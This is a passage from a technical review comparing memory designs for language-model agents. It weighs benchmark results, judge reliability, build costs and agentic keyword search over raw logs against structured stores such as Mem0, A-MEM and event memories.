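| A-MEM | 31.9% | 43.2% | 50.0% | 38.8% | – |
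| Mem0 | 21.0% | 31.1% | 25.7% | 24.3% | 53.6% |

In the MESA group's run with Qwen3-32B, AMA-Agent scored 4 points higher than the same model given the whole history, which confirms the original result. With Gemma-4-31B, a newer model of about the same size, the lead was half a point. Gemma with the whole history did slightly better on causal inference (64.3% against 62.2%), where a causality graph ought to help most, and clearly better on state updating (70.8% against 66.1%). AMA-Agent still did better on recall and state abstraction.

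Yang and colleagues measured 65.0% for the whole history with the same reader on the same 2,496 questions, 13 points above the original figure and 8 above AMA-Agent's. In both tests the reader received roughly 28,000 tokens of each log, but Yang and colleagues let it write up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and answer, three times the original limit, and kept more of the beginning of long logs. The extra room to reason probably explains most of the difference. Under these settings, even Qwen3-8B reached 57.6%, as much as AMA-Agent scored with the larger model.

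Yang and colleagues didn't run AMA-Agent, which might have gained from the same change. In Xu and colleagues' test, AMA-Agent scored 75.3%, ahead of their own VISTA at 73.1%, but took four times as long per trajectory. Mem0 scored 53.6% in that test and at most 31.1% in the others. Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, and Xu and colleagues' comparison has no whole-history baseline.

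MESA's tests also complicate the case against summaries. Its summary store alone scored 57.7%, a percentage point above AMA-Agent in the same test, while Yang and colleagues' rolling summary scored 36.1%. MESA's reader got about 5,700 tokens of summary per question, whereas the rolling summary was limited to 1,500 words. A long, detailed summary can keep a good share of a log in three of the six domains, where logs average under 20,000 tokens.

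The systems with the highest published scores for Qwen3-32B are newer. AMA-Bench's *Leaderboard* later listed HybridFocus at 62.5%, ahead of AMA-Agent at 56.9%, with most of its lead on state updating and state abstraction. MESA reached 65.1% in its authors' tests, and Yang and colleagues list VeraKV at 64.8%. Of these, only MESA scored above the 65.0% for the whole history, and only by 0.1 points. Yang and colleagues' own systems, Trajectory Memory and TallyMem, scored 5 to 6 points above the whole history in a comparison under matched settings.

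Careful selection improves accuracy mainly when the log is too long for the reader model's context window. Yang and colleagues tested this with five readers on 630 questions, chosen because they ask for counts, changes or lists. Readers given the whole history were 20 to 29 points less accurate on logs that didn't fit than on logs that did, although the two groups contain different questions. Compared with the whole history, Trajectory Memory scored from 2.3 points lower to 5.5 points higher when the log fitted, and 8.7 to 15.0 points higher when it didn't. For an agent whose runs stay within its model's window, these tests give little reason to build a memory for accuracy alone, although the cost of rereading the log remains.

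Small leads can also be due to chance. *Vestrum* (2026), which tunes the program around an agent using a few long episodes, reports two runs of the same finished system on the same 240 AMA-Bench questions, scoring 78.7% and then 74.2%. The system led GAM, a rival memory, by 12 points in the first run and 10 in the second, and only the first lead was statistically significant. Chance matters less with 2,496 questions, but MESA's scores still varied by about a point between random splits.

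### How far to trust the judge

Zhao and colleagues had people grade 300 of GPT 5.2's answers, and the model judge agreed with them on 92.7%. The judge was slightly too strict, rejecting 15 answers that people accepted and accepting 7 that people rejected. It also agreed with four other model judges on 85% to 93% of the same answers. The LoCoMo judge did much worse, accepting most of a set of deliberately wrong answers.

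Other checks are less reassuring. Yang and colleagues found that a second judge, gpt-oss-120b, was stricter than the official one and agreed with it on 86% to 88% of answers, though their two systems ranked in the same order under both. On questions whose answers a program had computed, the official judge accepted counts that were one or two too low. They also found 42 correct answers marked wrong, 29 because of errors in the answer key and 13 because of errors by the judge.

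*Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) reports a pilot on 18 AMA-Bench questions in which a second judge disagreed with the first on 59 of 193 answers. The second judge then failed its own reliability check, so the disagreements don't show which judge was wrong. Still, a one- or two-point lead on AMA-Bench could easily come from the judge, while the 30-point gap between the whole history and Mem0 could not.

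The benchmark also covers only one kind of use. Each memory system reads one finished log and answers 12 separate questions about it, and nothing carries over to the next trajectory. Zhao and colleagues name memory across tasks as the next thing to test. An agent in the middle of its work needs memory to choose its next action, and they tested that use separately in two environments.

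## Does structure beat plain retrieval over the raw record?

On AMA-Bench's agent logs, a single search over the original text did better than most systems that rewrite the log, but not AMA-Agent. Several studies from 2026 focus on this comparison, mostly on conversations, and plain retrieval usually wins. However, these studies mainly tested systems that extract facts and very few that store events, and plain retrieval often gave the reader model much more text.

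### Six memory systems against raw messages

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six memory systems with embedding search over unprocessed messages. It used the standard version of LongMemEval and BEAM-100K, which has 20 conversations of roughly 100,000 tokens and 20 questions about each. Qwen3-30B, an open model, built all the memory stores and answered all the questions, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. Two of the six systems are new to this report. SimpleMem extracts single facts with metadata from windows of 20 messages, and HyperMem extracts episodes and facts and groups them by topic.

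In the first comparison, each memory system used its own search method, and the raw-message search returned the ten closest messages. The last column shows the scores when GPT-4o mini wrote the stores instead.

| Method | LongMemEval | BEAM-100K | BEAM-100K, second writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages, Qwen3 embeddings | 78.0% | 56.0% | no writer |
| Raw messages, MiniLM embeddings | 63.2% | 56.2% | no writer |
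| LightMem | 64.0% | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| HyperMem | 61.8% | 40.1% | 34.7% |
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 42.7% | 54.2% |
| MemoryBank | 56.2% | 53.9% | 54.3% |
| A-MEM | 47.4% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| SimpleMem | 46.4% | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Whole history | 22.2% | 24.4% | no writer |

No memory system beat the best raw-message search on either test, with either writer. The margin was 14 points on LongMemEval and about two points on BEAM-100K, where two points is too small to mean much with 400 questions. Zhou and colleagues also tried searching only the user's messages, or pairs of messages. MemoryBank's score on BEAM-100K falls within the range of these variants (52.3% to 56.2%).

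The choice of embedding model mattered more than most of the differences between systems. With MiniLM, a small model that several memory systems use by default, raw messages scored slightly below LightMem on LongMemEval. Switching to the stronger model raised the raw-message score by almost 15 points. A paper that compares its memory system only with weak retrieval can therefore report a gain that better retrieval would remove.

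Zhou and colleagues then kept each store fixed and tried eight search methods with eight limits on the evidence, to separate the effect of the store from that of the search. Raw messages still scored higher overall. With the Qwen3 embeddings and 1,000 evidence tokens, the best raw-message method scored 73.2% on LongMemEval and the best memory system 69.0%. On BEAM-100K, the scores were 57.7% and 54.4%. Memory did better when the reader was a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, or when the evidence limit was tight.

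Memory systems clearly beat raw-message methods only on questions that the conversation doesn't answer. On those questions in BEAM-100K, the best memory system, HyperMem, scored 76.2% and the best raw-message method scored 61.2%. HyperMem also lost the most information in the next test. As with Mem0 on game logs, a store that returns little probably makes the reader model decline to answer more often, which is the correct response to these questions.

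In the next test, the reader received either exactly the messages that the benchmark marks as evidence or the records written from those messages. Raw messages scored 77.7% on BEAM-100K. MemoryBank scored 79.5% and A-MEM 78.8%, and both keep the original text alongside what they write. The others scored much lower: LightMem 68.5%, SimpleMem 62.1%, Mem0 59.1% and HyperMem 55.0%. The gap was widest on questions about the order of events, where raw messages scored 71.3% and Mem0, SimpleMem and HyperMem scored between 28% and 34%, although the reader had the records of all the right messages.

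Search was a problem for every method. The best scores MemoryBank and A-MEM achieved when they had to search for evidence were 21 to 22 points below their scores with perfect evidence, and raw messages had a similar gap.

*Reproducing LightMem*, an earlier study by the same group (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared LightMem with raw user messages under 11 search methods and equal evidence limits. At about 330 tokens per question, LightMem was 5.5 points more accurate on average, because more of its short entries fit. At about 935 tokens, the advantage was gone. With perfect evidence, raw messages scored 89.0% and LightMem's entries 77.7%. So LightMem's compression helps when there is room for only a few hundred tokens, which is rarely the case with current models.

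This study also helps explain the very low scores for the whole history. The same Qwen model answered 61% of LongMemEval questions correctly when it received only the user's messages, about 19,000 tokens, compared with 22% when it received the whole history, nearly 96,000 tokens. The two studies used different judges and slightly different sets of questions. The model performs poorly on long inputs, and a stronger model might not.

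### Questions that no single record answers

One might expect fact extraction to do better when an answer has to be worked out from many records. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of such questions. One question is how many of Vera's business trips go outside her home country. The records list where she is based, which country each city is in and which hotels she has booked, and a later record moves one booking to a city in her own country. The answer is two, and working it out requires nine of the eleven records. In the full version, the word "abroad" appears only in irrelevant records, such as a remark that Vera is abroad more than at her desk.

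The test has ten histories with 4,692 events in all and 1,503 questions about travel, shopping and university degrees. A program creates the events and computes the answers by rule before a model writes the text, so grading doesn't require a model judge. The names are invented so that the model answering the questions can't rely on general knowledge. For every method, that model was GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned off.

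| What the reader received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Exactly the supporting events | 96.0% |
| Whole history | 79.8% |
| BM25 | 58.3% |
| Mem0, the best of the four memory systems | 48.3% |
| The weakest of the four | 30.4% |

The other three memory systems were LightMem, MemoryOS and Cognee, which links extracted information in a graph. The memory systems answered between 73% and 93% of questions correctly when one supporting event was enough, but between 15% and 27% when ten or more were needed.

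The ten-point gap between Mem0 and BM25 isn't a fair measure of the two stores, because each method returned 15 items, but BM25's were whole sessions and Mem0's were short facts. Gao and colleagues also compared the methods at equal evidence limits on 400 of the questions. Mem0 reached 77.25% with 8,000 tokens and did not improve at higher limits. BM25 over single events scored 78.75% with 16,000 tokens, a difference of six questions. Using the whole history scored 80.0% on these 400 questions, almost the same as on the full set, so the two sets were probably about equally hard. Most of Mem0's deficit in the main comparison therefore seems to come from returning too little text.

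Returning more text doesn't fix every problem. Gao and colleagues asked the systems directly for the intermediate facts behind wrong answers, such as which country one trip went to. For 61% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the memory system, the system could return a fact when asked directly that it had missed for the original question. This is the evidence-chain problem again, since a question about trips abroad doesn't resemble a record of a hotel booking. For BM25, the figure was 67%.

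Mem0 also lost rules. Direct questions about a rule, such as a spending limit, got correct answers 17% of the time with Mem0, 8% with LightMem and 92% with BM25. Mem0 and LightMem would therefore be poor choices for an agent that has to follow a policy stated early in its history.

Changes that follow indirectly from a new record are hard for all the methods. For example, the changed hotel booking lowers Vera's count of trips abroad, but the new record doesn't include that count. After changes like this, the memory systems updated a previously correct answer 41% of the time, compared with 63% for raw retrieval. But BM25 over single events did so only 37% of the time, less than Mem0's 56%, so raw text had no advantage here when it was retrieved in small pieces.

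Scores on ordinary conversation tests don't predict these results. Gao and colleagues found that Mem0 beat BM25 on LongMemEval, 84.0% to 78.6%. Mem0 scored only 57.0% on the same benchmark in the comparison of six systems, where an older and smaller model wrote the facts and answered the questions. Most LongMemEval questions are about things users said about themselves, which Mem0's prompt is designed to extract.

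### What a store costs to build

Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory*, measured the time, energy use and accuracy of ten methods, seven of which use a language model to write a store. Their main test, MemoryAgentBench, covers finding facts, learning from examples in the history, understanding long texts and replacing outdated facts. Its average history length ranges from about 100,000 to 1.4 million tokens. They used GPT-4o mini as the language model.

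| Method | Time to build | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | under 1 second | 55.8% |
| HippoRAG 2 | about 277 seconds | 47.4% |
| GraphRAG | about 2,850 seconds | 47.0% |
| A-MEM | about 17,666 seconds | 42.1% |
| Mem0 | about 4,108 seconds | 26.8% |

GraphRAG extracts entities and relations and keeps the source passages. A-MEM took nearly five hours to build its notes and was 14 points less accurate than a keyword index built in under a second.

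BM25 was accurate but slower than Mem0, taking about 7.4 seconds per question compared with 2.2. Each method could return ten entries. If BM25's entries were the 4,096-token chunks in which the histories were supplied, the model answering the question had to read up to about 41,000 tokens.

The gap was smaller on LongMemEval with Qwen3-32B, where BM25 scored 47.0%, GraphRAG 46.0%, HippoRAG 2 44.3% and A-MEM 42.7%. Embedding search scored 39.8%, lower than all three structured systems. GraphRAG answered three fewer of the 300 questions correctly than BM25, but used 2,082 kilojoules compared with BM25's 582. A-MEM used 14,864 kilojoules. These totals include the energy used to generate the answers.

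### How many questions repay the cost of building

A store that is expensive to build can still be cheaper overall if it makes each answer cheaper. Let $W$ be the cost of writing the store, $r_s$ the cost of answering one question from it, and $r_p$ the cost of answering one question with plain retrieval, whose index costs almost nothing. After $N$ questions, the store has cost $W + N r_s$ and plain retrieval $N r_p$. The two are equal at

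$$N^* = \frac{W}{r_p - r_s}$$

If $r_s$ is as large as $r_p$, the store never repays its cost.

For Mem0 and BM25 in the table above, this gives $4{,}108 / (7.4 - 2.2) \approx 790$ questions about the same history, assuming the build time is for one history. A-MEM would need $17{,}666 / 7.4 \approx 2{,}400$ questions even if it answered instantly. HippoRAG 2 apparently wasn't faster than BM25 per question, so it would never make up for its 277-second build time.

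Other studies report very different numbers. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compares a store of extracted facts with GPT-5 mini reading the whole history of about 100,000 tokens, with the discount for cached text applied. The table lists this comparison with the others.

| Store | Replaces | Cost to build | Saved per question | Questions to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, Omri and colleagues | BM25 | 4,108 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 790 |
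| LightMem, Zhou and colleagues (LightMem study) | raw user messages | 119,884 tokens | 374 tokens | 321 |
| LightMem, Zhou and colleagues (six systems) | all raw messages | 113,900 tokens | about 1,100 tokens | about 100 |
| Mem0, Zhou and colleagues (six systems) | all raw messages | 697,600 tokens | none | never |
| Four systems, Gao and colleagues | BM25 over sessions | at most $2.57 for ten histories | at least 2.4 cents | at most about 11 per history |
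| Extracted facts, *Beyond the Context Window* | whole history | about 2 cents more to start | about 0.2 cents | 10 |

How quickly a store pays for itself depends mostly on the method it replaces. It does so quickly against a method that shows the reader a lot of text, such as the whole history or 15 full sessions, but takes hundreds of questions against a search that returns ten short messages. The cost per question falls quickly with use. For LoCoMo conversations, *MemoryCPT* (2026) calculates that its own store costs 2.6 cents per answer for a single question and about 0.06 cents by 100 questions. Each LongMemEval history has only one question, so the cost of building the store can't be spread over several.

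These break-even points also ignore accuracy. Mem0 was right about half as often as BM25 in Omri and colleagues' test, so some of the time it saved went into wrong answers. If $a_s$ and $a_p$ are the shares of correct answers, the cost per correct answer is equal when

$$\frac{W + N r_s}{N a_s} = \frac{r_p}{a_p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{W}{\dfrac{a_s}{a_p}\, r_p - r_s}$$

With $a_s = 0.268$ and $a_p = 0.558$, Mem0 needs about 3,000 questions instead of 790.

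An agent's history grows as it works, so it has to keep recording new steps. LightMem used about 120,000 tokens to process roughly 19,000 tokens of user messages, or about six tokens per message token. If that ratio held for an agent's steps of 1,000 tokens, recording each step would take about 6,000 tokens, and the agent would have to query its memory around 17 times per step to save as many. An agent that consults its memory once before each action would use far more tokens than it saved. The ratio would probably be lower for longer steps, and rules can fill in many fields of an action log without using model tokens.

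Using a cheaper model to write the memory also lowers $W$. GraphRAG scored about 47% to 48% whether GPT-4o mini or the tiny Qwen3-1.7B built its graph. Other systems are more sensitive to the choice of model. MIRIX, in which several specialised agents write to separate stores, failed completely with Qwen3-1.7B because the model couldn't produce valid tool calls.

Developers can build the store in the background to avoid a wait, but then it falls behind. When Omri and colleagues simulated a new session every five seconds, Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem, MIRIX and Letta (the successor to MemGPT) all answered from stores that lacked one or more recent sessions, while BM25 was always up to date. This delay matters when an agent's next action depends on what it did a minute ago.

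### Where structure catches up

Omri and colleagues warn that BM25 ranks first on an average that includes many tests rewarding exact word matches. In the harder categories, which need several facts or reasoning about time, its lead over the structured systems shrinks or reverses.

Results from other groups support this. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) reprints scores for six parts of MemoryAgentBench, all with GPT-4o mini. HippoRAG 2 averaged 53.2% to BM25's 48.8% and led 66% to 56% on multi-hop questions, but BM25 did better on EventQA, 74.6% to 67.6%. The six parts leave out learning from examples and understanding long texts, which may be why HippoRAG 2 beats BM25 here but loses to it in Omri and colleagues' average.

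*MemCode* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it changes only the search that runs alongside the system's embedding search. One version uses BM25, and the other matches discrete codes that represent the meaning of the stored facts. Both versions search extracted facts, so the experiment doesn't test structure against raw text. On 1,540 LoCoMo questions, the codes scored 78.1% and BM25 76.8%, a gap that could be chance. On the 321 questions about time, the codes led by 6.2 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Only the codes got 35 of those questions right, and only BM25 got another 15 right. The codes also led by 4.3 points on multi-hop questions, but were level on single facts and behind on questions that need outside knowledge. *EngramRAG* (2026), a graph memory, also found more of the evidence than BM25 in its top five results, by 62.3% to 56.1% on questions about time and 61.2%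 to 56.6% on multi-hop questions. Those figures measure the search, not the answers.

The best design also depends on the length of the history. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compares five memory designs on generated chats and emails for six fictional users, after three weeks and after nine. A short, fixed-size summary updated by a model was the most accurate at three weeks, at 94.2%. By nine weeks it had dropped old material, and its accuracy on questions about the early weeks had fallen from 96% to 72%. The accuracy of a graph that records who said what rose to 90%. Reading the whole transcript was about as accurate as the best memory system at nine weeks, but cost roughly twice as much per question. Most of the tests above use histories that are short by this standard.

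### Original text, extracted facts and events

The systems in these studies store very different things.

| What the store contains | Systems |
|---|---|
| Facts or short statements extracted by a model | Mem0, LightMem, SimpleMem, Cognee |
| Original text with added notes, summaries or a graph | MemoryBank, A-MEM, HippoRAG 2, GraphRAG, MemMachine |
| Layers of recent messages, summaries and longer-term records | MemoryOS, Letta |
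| Events or episodes extracted by a model | EMem; HyperMem and MIRIX in part |

The comparison of six systems included one partial event memory, HyperMem, and MemDerive included none. Omri and colleagues tested MIRIX, which keeps episodes in one of its several stores. It scored lowest on LongMemEval, at 20%.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, tested EMem and MemMachine against a plain method, RAW-RAG. It cuts the history into 256-token pieces, retrieves the 128 whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and uses a small ranking model to choose the best 15. RAW-RAG came first among the memory systems in six of seven settings across four benchmarks, by margins from 0.13 to 5.53 points. Many of the rival scores come from other papers, so the smallest margins mean little.

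MemMachine, which keeps the original conversation, was the only system to beat RAW-RAG overall in any setting. Bao and colleagues tested what each store had kept by using the answer key to pick its best evidence. On MEME, a test of changing facts, RAW-RAG and MemMachine both scored about 57.5%, compared with 61.6% for the original sessions. The systems that had rewritten the text did much worse. When Bao and colleagues added a step to RAW-RAG that extracts single facts, its score on MemoryAgentBench fell from 48.3% to 28.7%. Mem0 scored slightly higher on LoCoMo when it could only add facts (69.4%) than when it could also change or delete them (67.4%).

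On the 470 LongMemEval questions that have an answer, EMem scored 83.0% and RAW-RAG 87.8% with the same embedding model. Most of that gap comes from 30 questions about users' preferences, where EMem scored 47% and RAW-RAG 100%. Without them, RAW-RAG led by 1.4 points. EMem was ahead on LongMemEval questions that require combining information from several sessions, by 82.1% to 76.3%, and on MEME questions that require gathering scattered facts, by 36% to about 20%.

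EMem's records also seemed easier to use. When the retrieved text was sufficient, the reader answered 89.7% of MemoryAgentBench questions correctly with EMem and 84.4% with RAW-RAG. These were different sets of questions, though, so EMem's higher accuracy may be partly due to easier questions. EMem's text was sufficient for only 35% of the questions, compared with 45% for RAW-RAG. This fits the results from EdgeMem, which indexes the original turns instead of rewriting them.

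None of the four large comparisons (Zhou et al., Gao et al., Omri et al. and Bao et al.) included S3Mem, SEEM, REMem or CompassMem. The only scores comparing those systems with plain retrieval come from the groups that built them.

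## Can a capable model search its own log instead?

In most of the comparisons so far, a program searched the history once and the model had to answer from whatever came back. Agentic search lets the model search again. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model breaks a question into parts, searches for each, works out what is missing from the results and tries a different query. No model has to write a store beforehand, so nearly all the computation happens when someone asks a question.

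### How the search works

Most systems give the model some combination of these tools:

- keyword search, through BM25 or grep, a standard command that returns every line matching a pattern;
- filters that limit the search to certain dates or steps;
- a way to read the turns or steps on either side of a match;
- SQL queries or short shell and Python programs, which can also sort and count.

AMA-Agent's search tools are of this kind. The search ends when the model judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit, which is four rounds in one system below and 100 model calls in another.

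This is how a model could use the ten-step lab log to find where the agent was two steps after its second visit to the lab bench:

```
search 1   lines containing "lab bench"
result     step 2    lab bench
           step 6    returns to lab bench
           step 10   returns to lab bench
search 2   steps 6 to 8
result     step 6    returns to lab bench
           step 7    heats flask
           step 8    goes to storeroom
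answer     the storeroom
```

The first search returns the same three steps that similarity retrieval found, but the model can now pick out the second visit and go to a step that shares no words with the question. It needs only step numbers for this, not event units. The same method answers the invoice agent's question at step 600. A search for "defaults.json" finds the earliest mention at step 213, whose output includes the file's original contents.

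However, the method depends on the wording of the log. If step 6 read "walks back to the workbench", a search for "lab bench" would find only steps 2 and 10, and the model would mistake step 10 for the second visit. A careful model might also search for "bench", but nothing in the first result shows that a visit is missing.

### Searching chat logs

*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, from August 2026, tests ReFind, a system that lets a model search past conversations for up to four rounds. In each round, the model chooses keywords and can set a date range. A program then ranks conversation turns by BM25, moves up those from sessions with several matches, and returns the top five with two turns on either side of each. It skips sessions it has already returned. The model saves useful results as notes, which the program arranges by date, and a separate call answers the question from them.

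In one example, a model must answer whether the user visited a museum with a friend two months ago. Its first search returns a visit with a friend five months earlier and a visit with the user's father the previous month. The model then limits the search to the right month, finds no visit with a friend and answers "no". A single similarity search would probably have ranked the misleading visit with the friend near the top.

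The main comparison tests every method with GPT-4o mini on the six parts of MemoryAgentBench mentioned earlier, about 2,800 questions in total.

| Test | Questions | ReFind | HippoRAG 2 | BM25, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop questions | 100 | 83.0% | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| Multi-hop questions | 100 | 69.0% | 66.0% | 56.0% |
| LongMemEval | 300 | 51.3% | 50.7% | 45.3% |
| EventQA | 1,500 | 74.1% | 67.6% | 74.6% |
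| Updated facts, single-hop | 400 | 62.7% | 54.0% | 48.0% |
| Updated facts, multi-hop | 400 | 8.8% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Average of the six | | 58.2% | 53.2% | 48.8% |

HippoRAG 2 was the best of the structured memories. ReFind beat it by two questions on LongMemEval and three on the multi-hop test, so most of the evidence comes from the other four tests. The rival systems' scores come from an earlier paper that used the same model and scoring. None of the rivals stores event units like S3Mem's.

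A smaller experiment with GPT-5 mini on 50 LongMemEval questions shows which parts of ReFind matter. The full system scored 93.2% on average over five runs. It scored 84.7% when limited to one search and 84.0% without the neighbouring turns. With repeated searches but no neighbouring turns, date filter, session ranking or skipping, it scored 78.7%. Repeated searching isn't enough by itself, and reading the turns around a match matters about as much as searching repeatedly, as it did for step 8 in the lab log. Replacing BM25 with embeddings gave 91.3%, a difference of about one question. GAM, another system in which an agent searches the raw record, scored 70% on the same questions.

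*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 LongMemEval questions, using five models and four agent programs. When the results went straight into the model's context, grep scored higher in all ten model-program combinations. When the program saved the results to a file that the model had to open, embedding search scored higher in five of the ten. With grep, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scored 93.1% when the results went into its context and 55.2% when they were in a file.

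The study is weaker evidence for searching raw logs than its title suggests. The searchable files also contained events with normalised dates that an earlier processing step had extracted from the conversations. One of the agent programs, Chronos, began every question with the top 15 results from an embedding search, even in the grep condition.

The scores also varied between experiments. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos and the full history, grep beat embedding search by 93.1% to 83.6% in the first experiment, but embedding search led by 92.2% to 89.7% in the second, although the setting appears to be the same. Differences of ten points between search methods may not be reliable here.

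### Dropping old context but keeping the log

An agent can also search its own log while it is still working. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) combines this with compaction in a system called GrepMem, which saves every message and tool output in a plain text file. After the first compaction, the model can search this file with grep. Results come ten at a time, oldest first, each labeled with its step. The model can also request only the number of matching lines.

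The scores below are for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with a 32,768-token window, after separate training with each of several ways of managing context.

| Task | Summaries only | Masking | MemGPT-style | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three research questions in one session | 38.1% | 34.8% | 39.9% | 46.9% |
| AMA-Bench, every method can search the log | 45.5% | 44.5% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| AMA-Bench, questions come after the log | 45.2% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
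| Exact values from a long stream of records | 13.9% | 20.7% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Finding and counting entries in service logs | 6.6% | 6.6% | 50.0% | 95.3% |

The last two tasks use streams of up to 968,000 tokens and ask about details that a summary can't be expected to keep. The searchable log helps a great deal on these tasks. The MemGPT-style memory also keeps every message, so its lower score on service logs probably comes from its search tool, which finds and counts whole messages. Each message can contain many log entries, and GrepMem's tool counts the matching lines.

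The gain on research questions is less certain. Before training, summaries alone scored 45.2% and GrepMem 40.9%. Training raised GrepMem's score and lowered the summaries-only score, which was still 42.9% at the second-to-last evaluation. GrepMem's 8.8-point lead therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

On AMA-Bench, the searchable log hardly helped. When the questions came after the log, GrepMem scored 0.9 points higher than summaries but used 2.3 times as many tokens. Yang, Shi and Zhao point out that many of these questions concern causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve. Even on logs that exceeded the context window, the gain was only 2.3 points and wasn't statistically significant.

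Results with stronger models also suggest that a searchable log can make up for a smaller context. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 a complete log of its actions in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games whose rules the player has to discover. The model scored 44.3% when its context was compacted at 64,000 tokens and 41.2% when it was compacted at 244,000, a difference within the margin of error. An agent without the log scored lower with the smaller limit than with the larger one.

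GPT-5.5's score in these games rose from 23.1% when it could only read the log to 27.2% with grep as well, and to 38.3% with Python. Each log entry includes a 64 × 64 grid of symbols, and a program can compare these grids from one step to the next, which a keyword search can't do.

### Logs too long for any context window

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on agent logs. Its 451 questions are about websites that web agents had used, including how pages change after an action and which mistakes recur. Each question comes with 100 past trajectories (about 25 million tokens) or roughly 500 (about 115 million). Each memory method collects evidence, and the same reader model answers from up to 200,000 tokens of it.

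| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Plain RAG over slices of the logs | 40.1% |
| Best RAG baseline | 48.5% |
| Search over raw observations, events and strategy notes | 57.8% |
| Codex searching the raw log files | 69.3% |
| Codex with added instructions, file lists and scripts | 72.5% |

The third method includes records of state changes, so it is partly an event memory, and it beat the best RAG baseline by about nine points. Codex did better still when given only the files, but it took about 182 seconds per question, nearly seven times as long as the event and note memory. The added instructions, lists and scripts made Codex 32% faster and slightly more accurate. These results are the best evidence for agentic search over agent logs, because the histories are far too long to show to any model in full and people wrote the questions.

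### Do stronger models need less designed memory?

*MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tests this directly on one LoCoMo conversation with 419 turns and 152 questions. It compares four memory methods with three coding agents that searched the conversation file: Pi (open source), Codex and Claude Code. Each ran with a weak model (GPT-4o mini), a stronger one (GPT-6 Luna) and the strongest (Claude Opus 5.5). Zep, one of the memory methods, builds a graph of dated facts. The last two columns are for Opus 5.5, and the costs include building the store.

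| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5, 88 questions without photos | Total cost, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 74% | 92% | 95% | 99% | $17.84 |
| BM25 | 74% | 82% | 90% | 94% | about $2 |
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% | 99% | about $37 |
| Zep | 43% | 51% | 87% | 94% | about $7 |
| Pi | 63% | 91% | 99% | 100% | $6.95 |
| Codex | 28% | 88% | 98% | 99% | $25.41 |
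| Claude Code | 29% | 91% | 97% | 99% | $28.41 |

Mem0 beat reading the whole conversation only with the weakest model. The agents did poorly with that model, and Claude Code almost never opened the file. With Opus 5.5, the agents scored highest, but most of their lead is explained by the fact that only they could read the captions of photos in the conversation. On the 88 questions without photo evidence, five of the seven methods scored 99% or 100% with Opus 5.5, so those questions were too easy to show which of the five is best. On those questions, Pi's advantage is that it costs about 40% as much as reading the whole conversation.

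The results come from one run per combination, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers leniently. The conversation fits easily in every model's context window. GPT-6 Luna scored 92% by reading all of it, for 29 cents in total, which was cheaper and slightly more accurate than any of the agents.

Peng also had each model answer from stores the other models had written. Opus 5.5 scored 45% with the Zep graph written by GPT-4o mini and 87% with its own. With Mem0, it scored 84% and 95%, respectively. A store therefore limits every model that later reads it. This is the best argument for keeping the raw log, which loses nothing when a better model replaces the old one.

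In the same experiment, GPT-4o mini scored 89% with the facts that Opus 5.5 had extracted for Mem0, compared with 74% when it read the whole conversation. Designed memory is useful here because a strong model can write the store and a cheap model can answer many questions from it. At these prices, this setup would cost less than Pi with Opus 5.5 only after roughly 580 questions about the same history, and its answers would still be less accurate.

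Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, makes the broader claim that an agent using SQL queries and search over its own event log matches or beats specialised systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that it improves as models do. He also reports that reorganising memories in idle time adds nothing for strong models. The report, dated 2 December, comes from Hatchery, which sells infrastructure for agents and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The title refers to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat systems with built-in human knowledge.

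Kumar's reasoning is that the writer of a store must compress the history before anyone knows the question, while search puts off that compression until the question arrives. In the notation of information theory, if a store $M$ comes only from the log $X$, then for any answer $A$

$$I(M;A)\le I(X;A)$$

so the store can't contain more information about the answer than the log does. But a reader has limited time and attention, and may get more from a short store than from a log of a million tokens. GPT-4o mini did exactly that with the facts from Opus 5.5. Stronger models narrow this gap because they search better and read more reliably. Whether they close it depends on how long the log is and how hard the evidence is to find.

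Letta (2025), which develops agent memory software, argued earlier that a better search tool doesn't help if the agent can't use it well, for example because the tool was rare in its training data. This may explain why grep does well, since models trained for coding have seen it often. It also suggests that model weakness alone doesn't explain poor results. GPT-4o mini failed as a coding agent in Peng's test but did well in ReFind, where it had three simple actions and instructions to save evidence after every search.

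### Where search over a raw log falls short

The most obvious problem is that keyword search misses paraphrases. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) measured this on curated document collections. Replacing keyword search with embedding search raised the average score of the retrieved material from 0.33 to 0.60 across all questions, and by 0.45 on the 326 questions where keyword search had failed. A developer can give an agent both kinds of search, although ReFind did no better when it combined them. Event records offer another solution, because their writer can use the same words for the same kind of event throughout.

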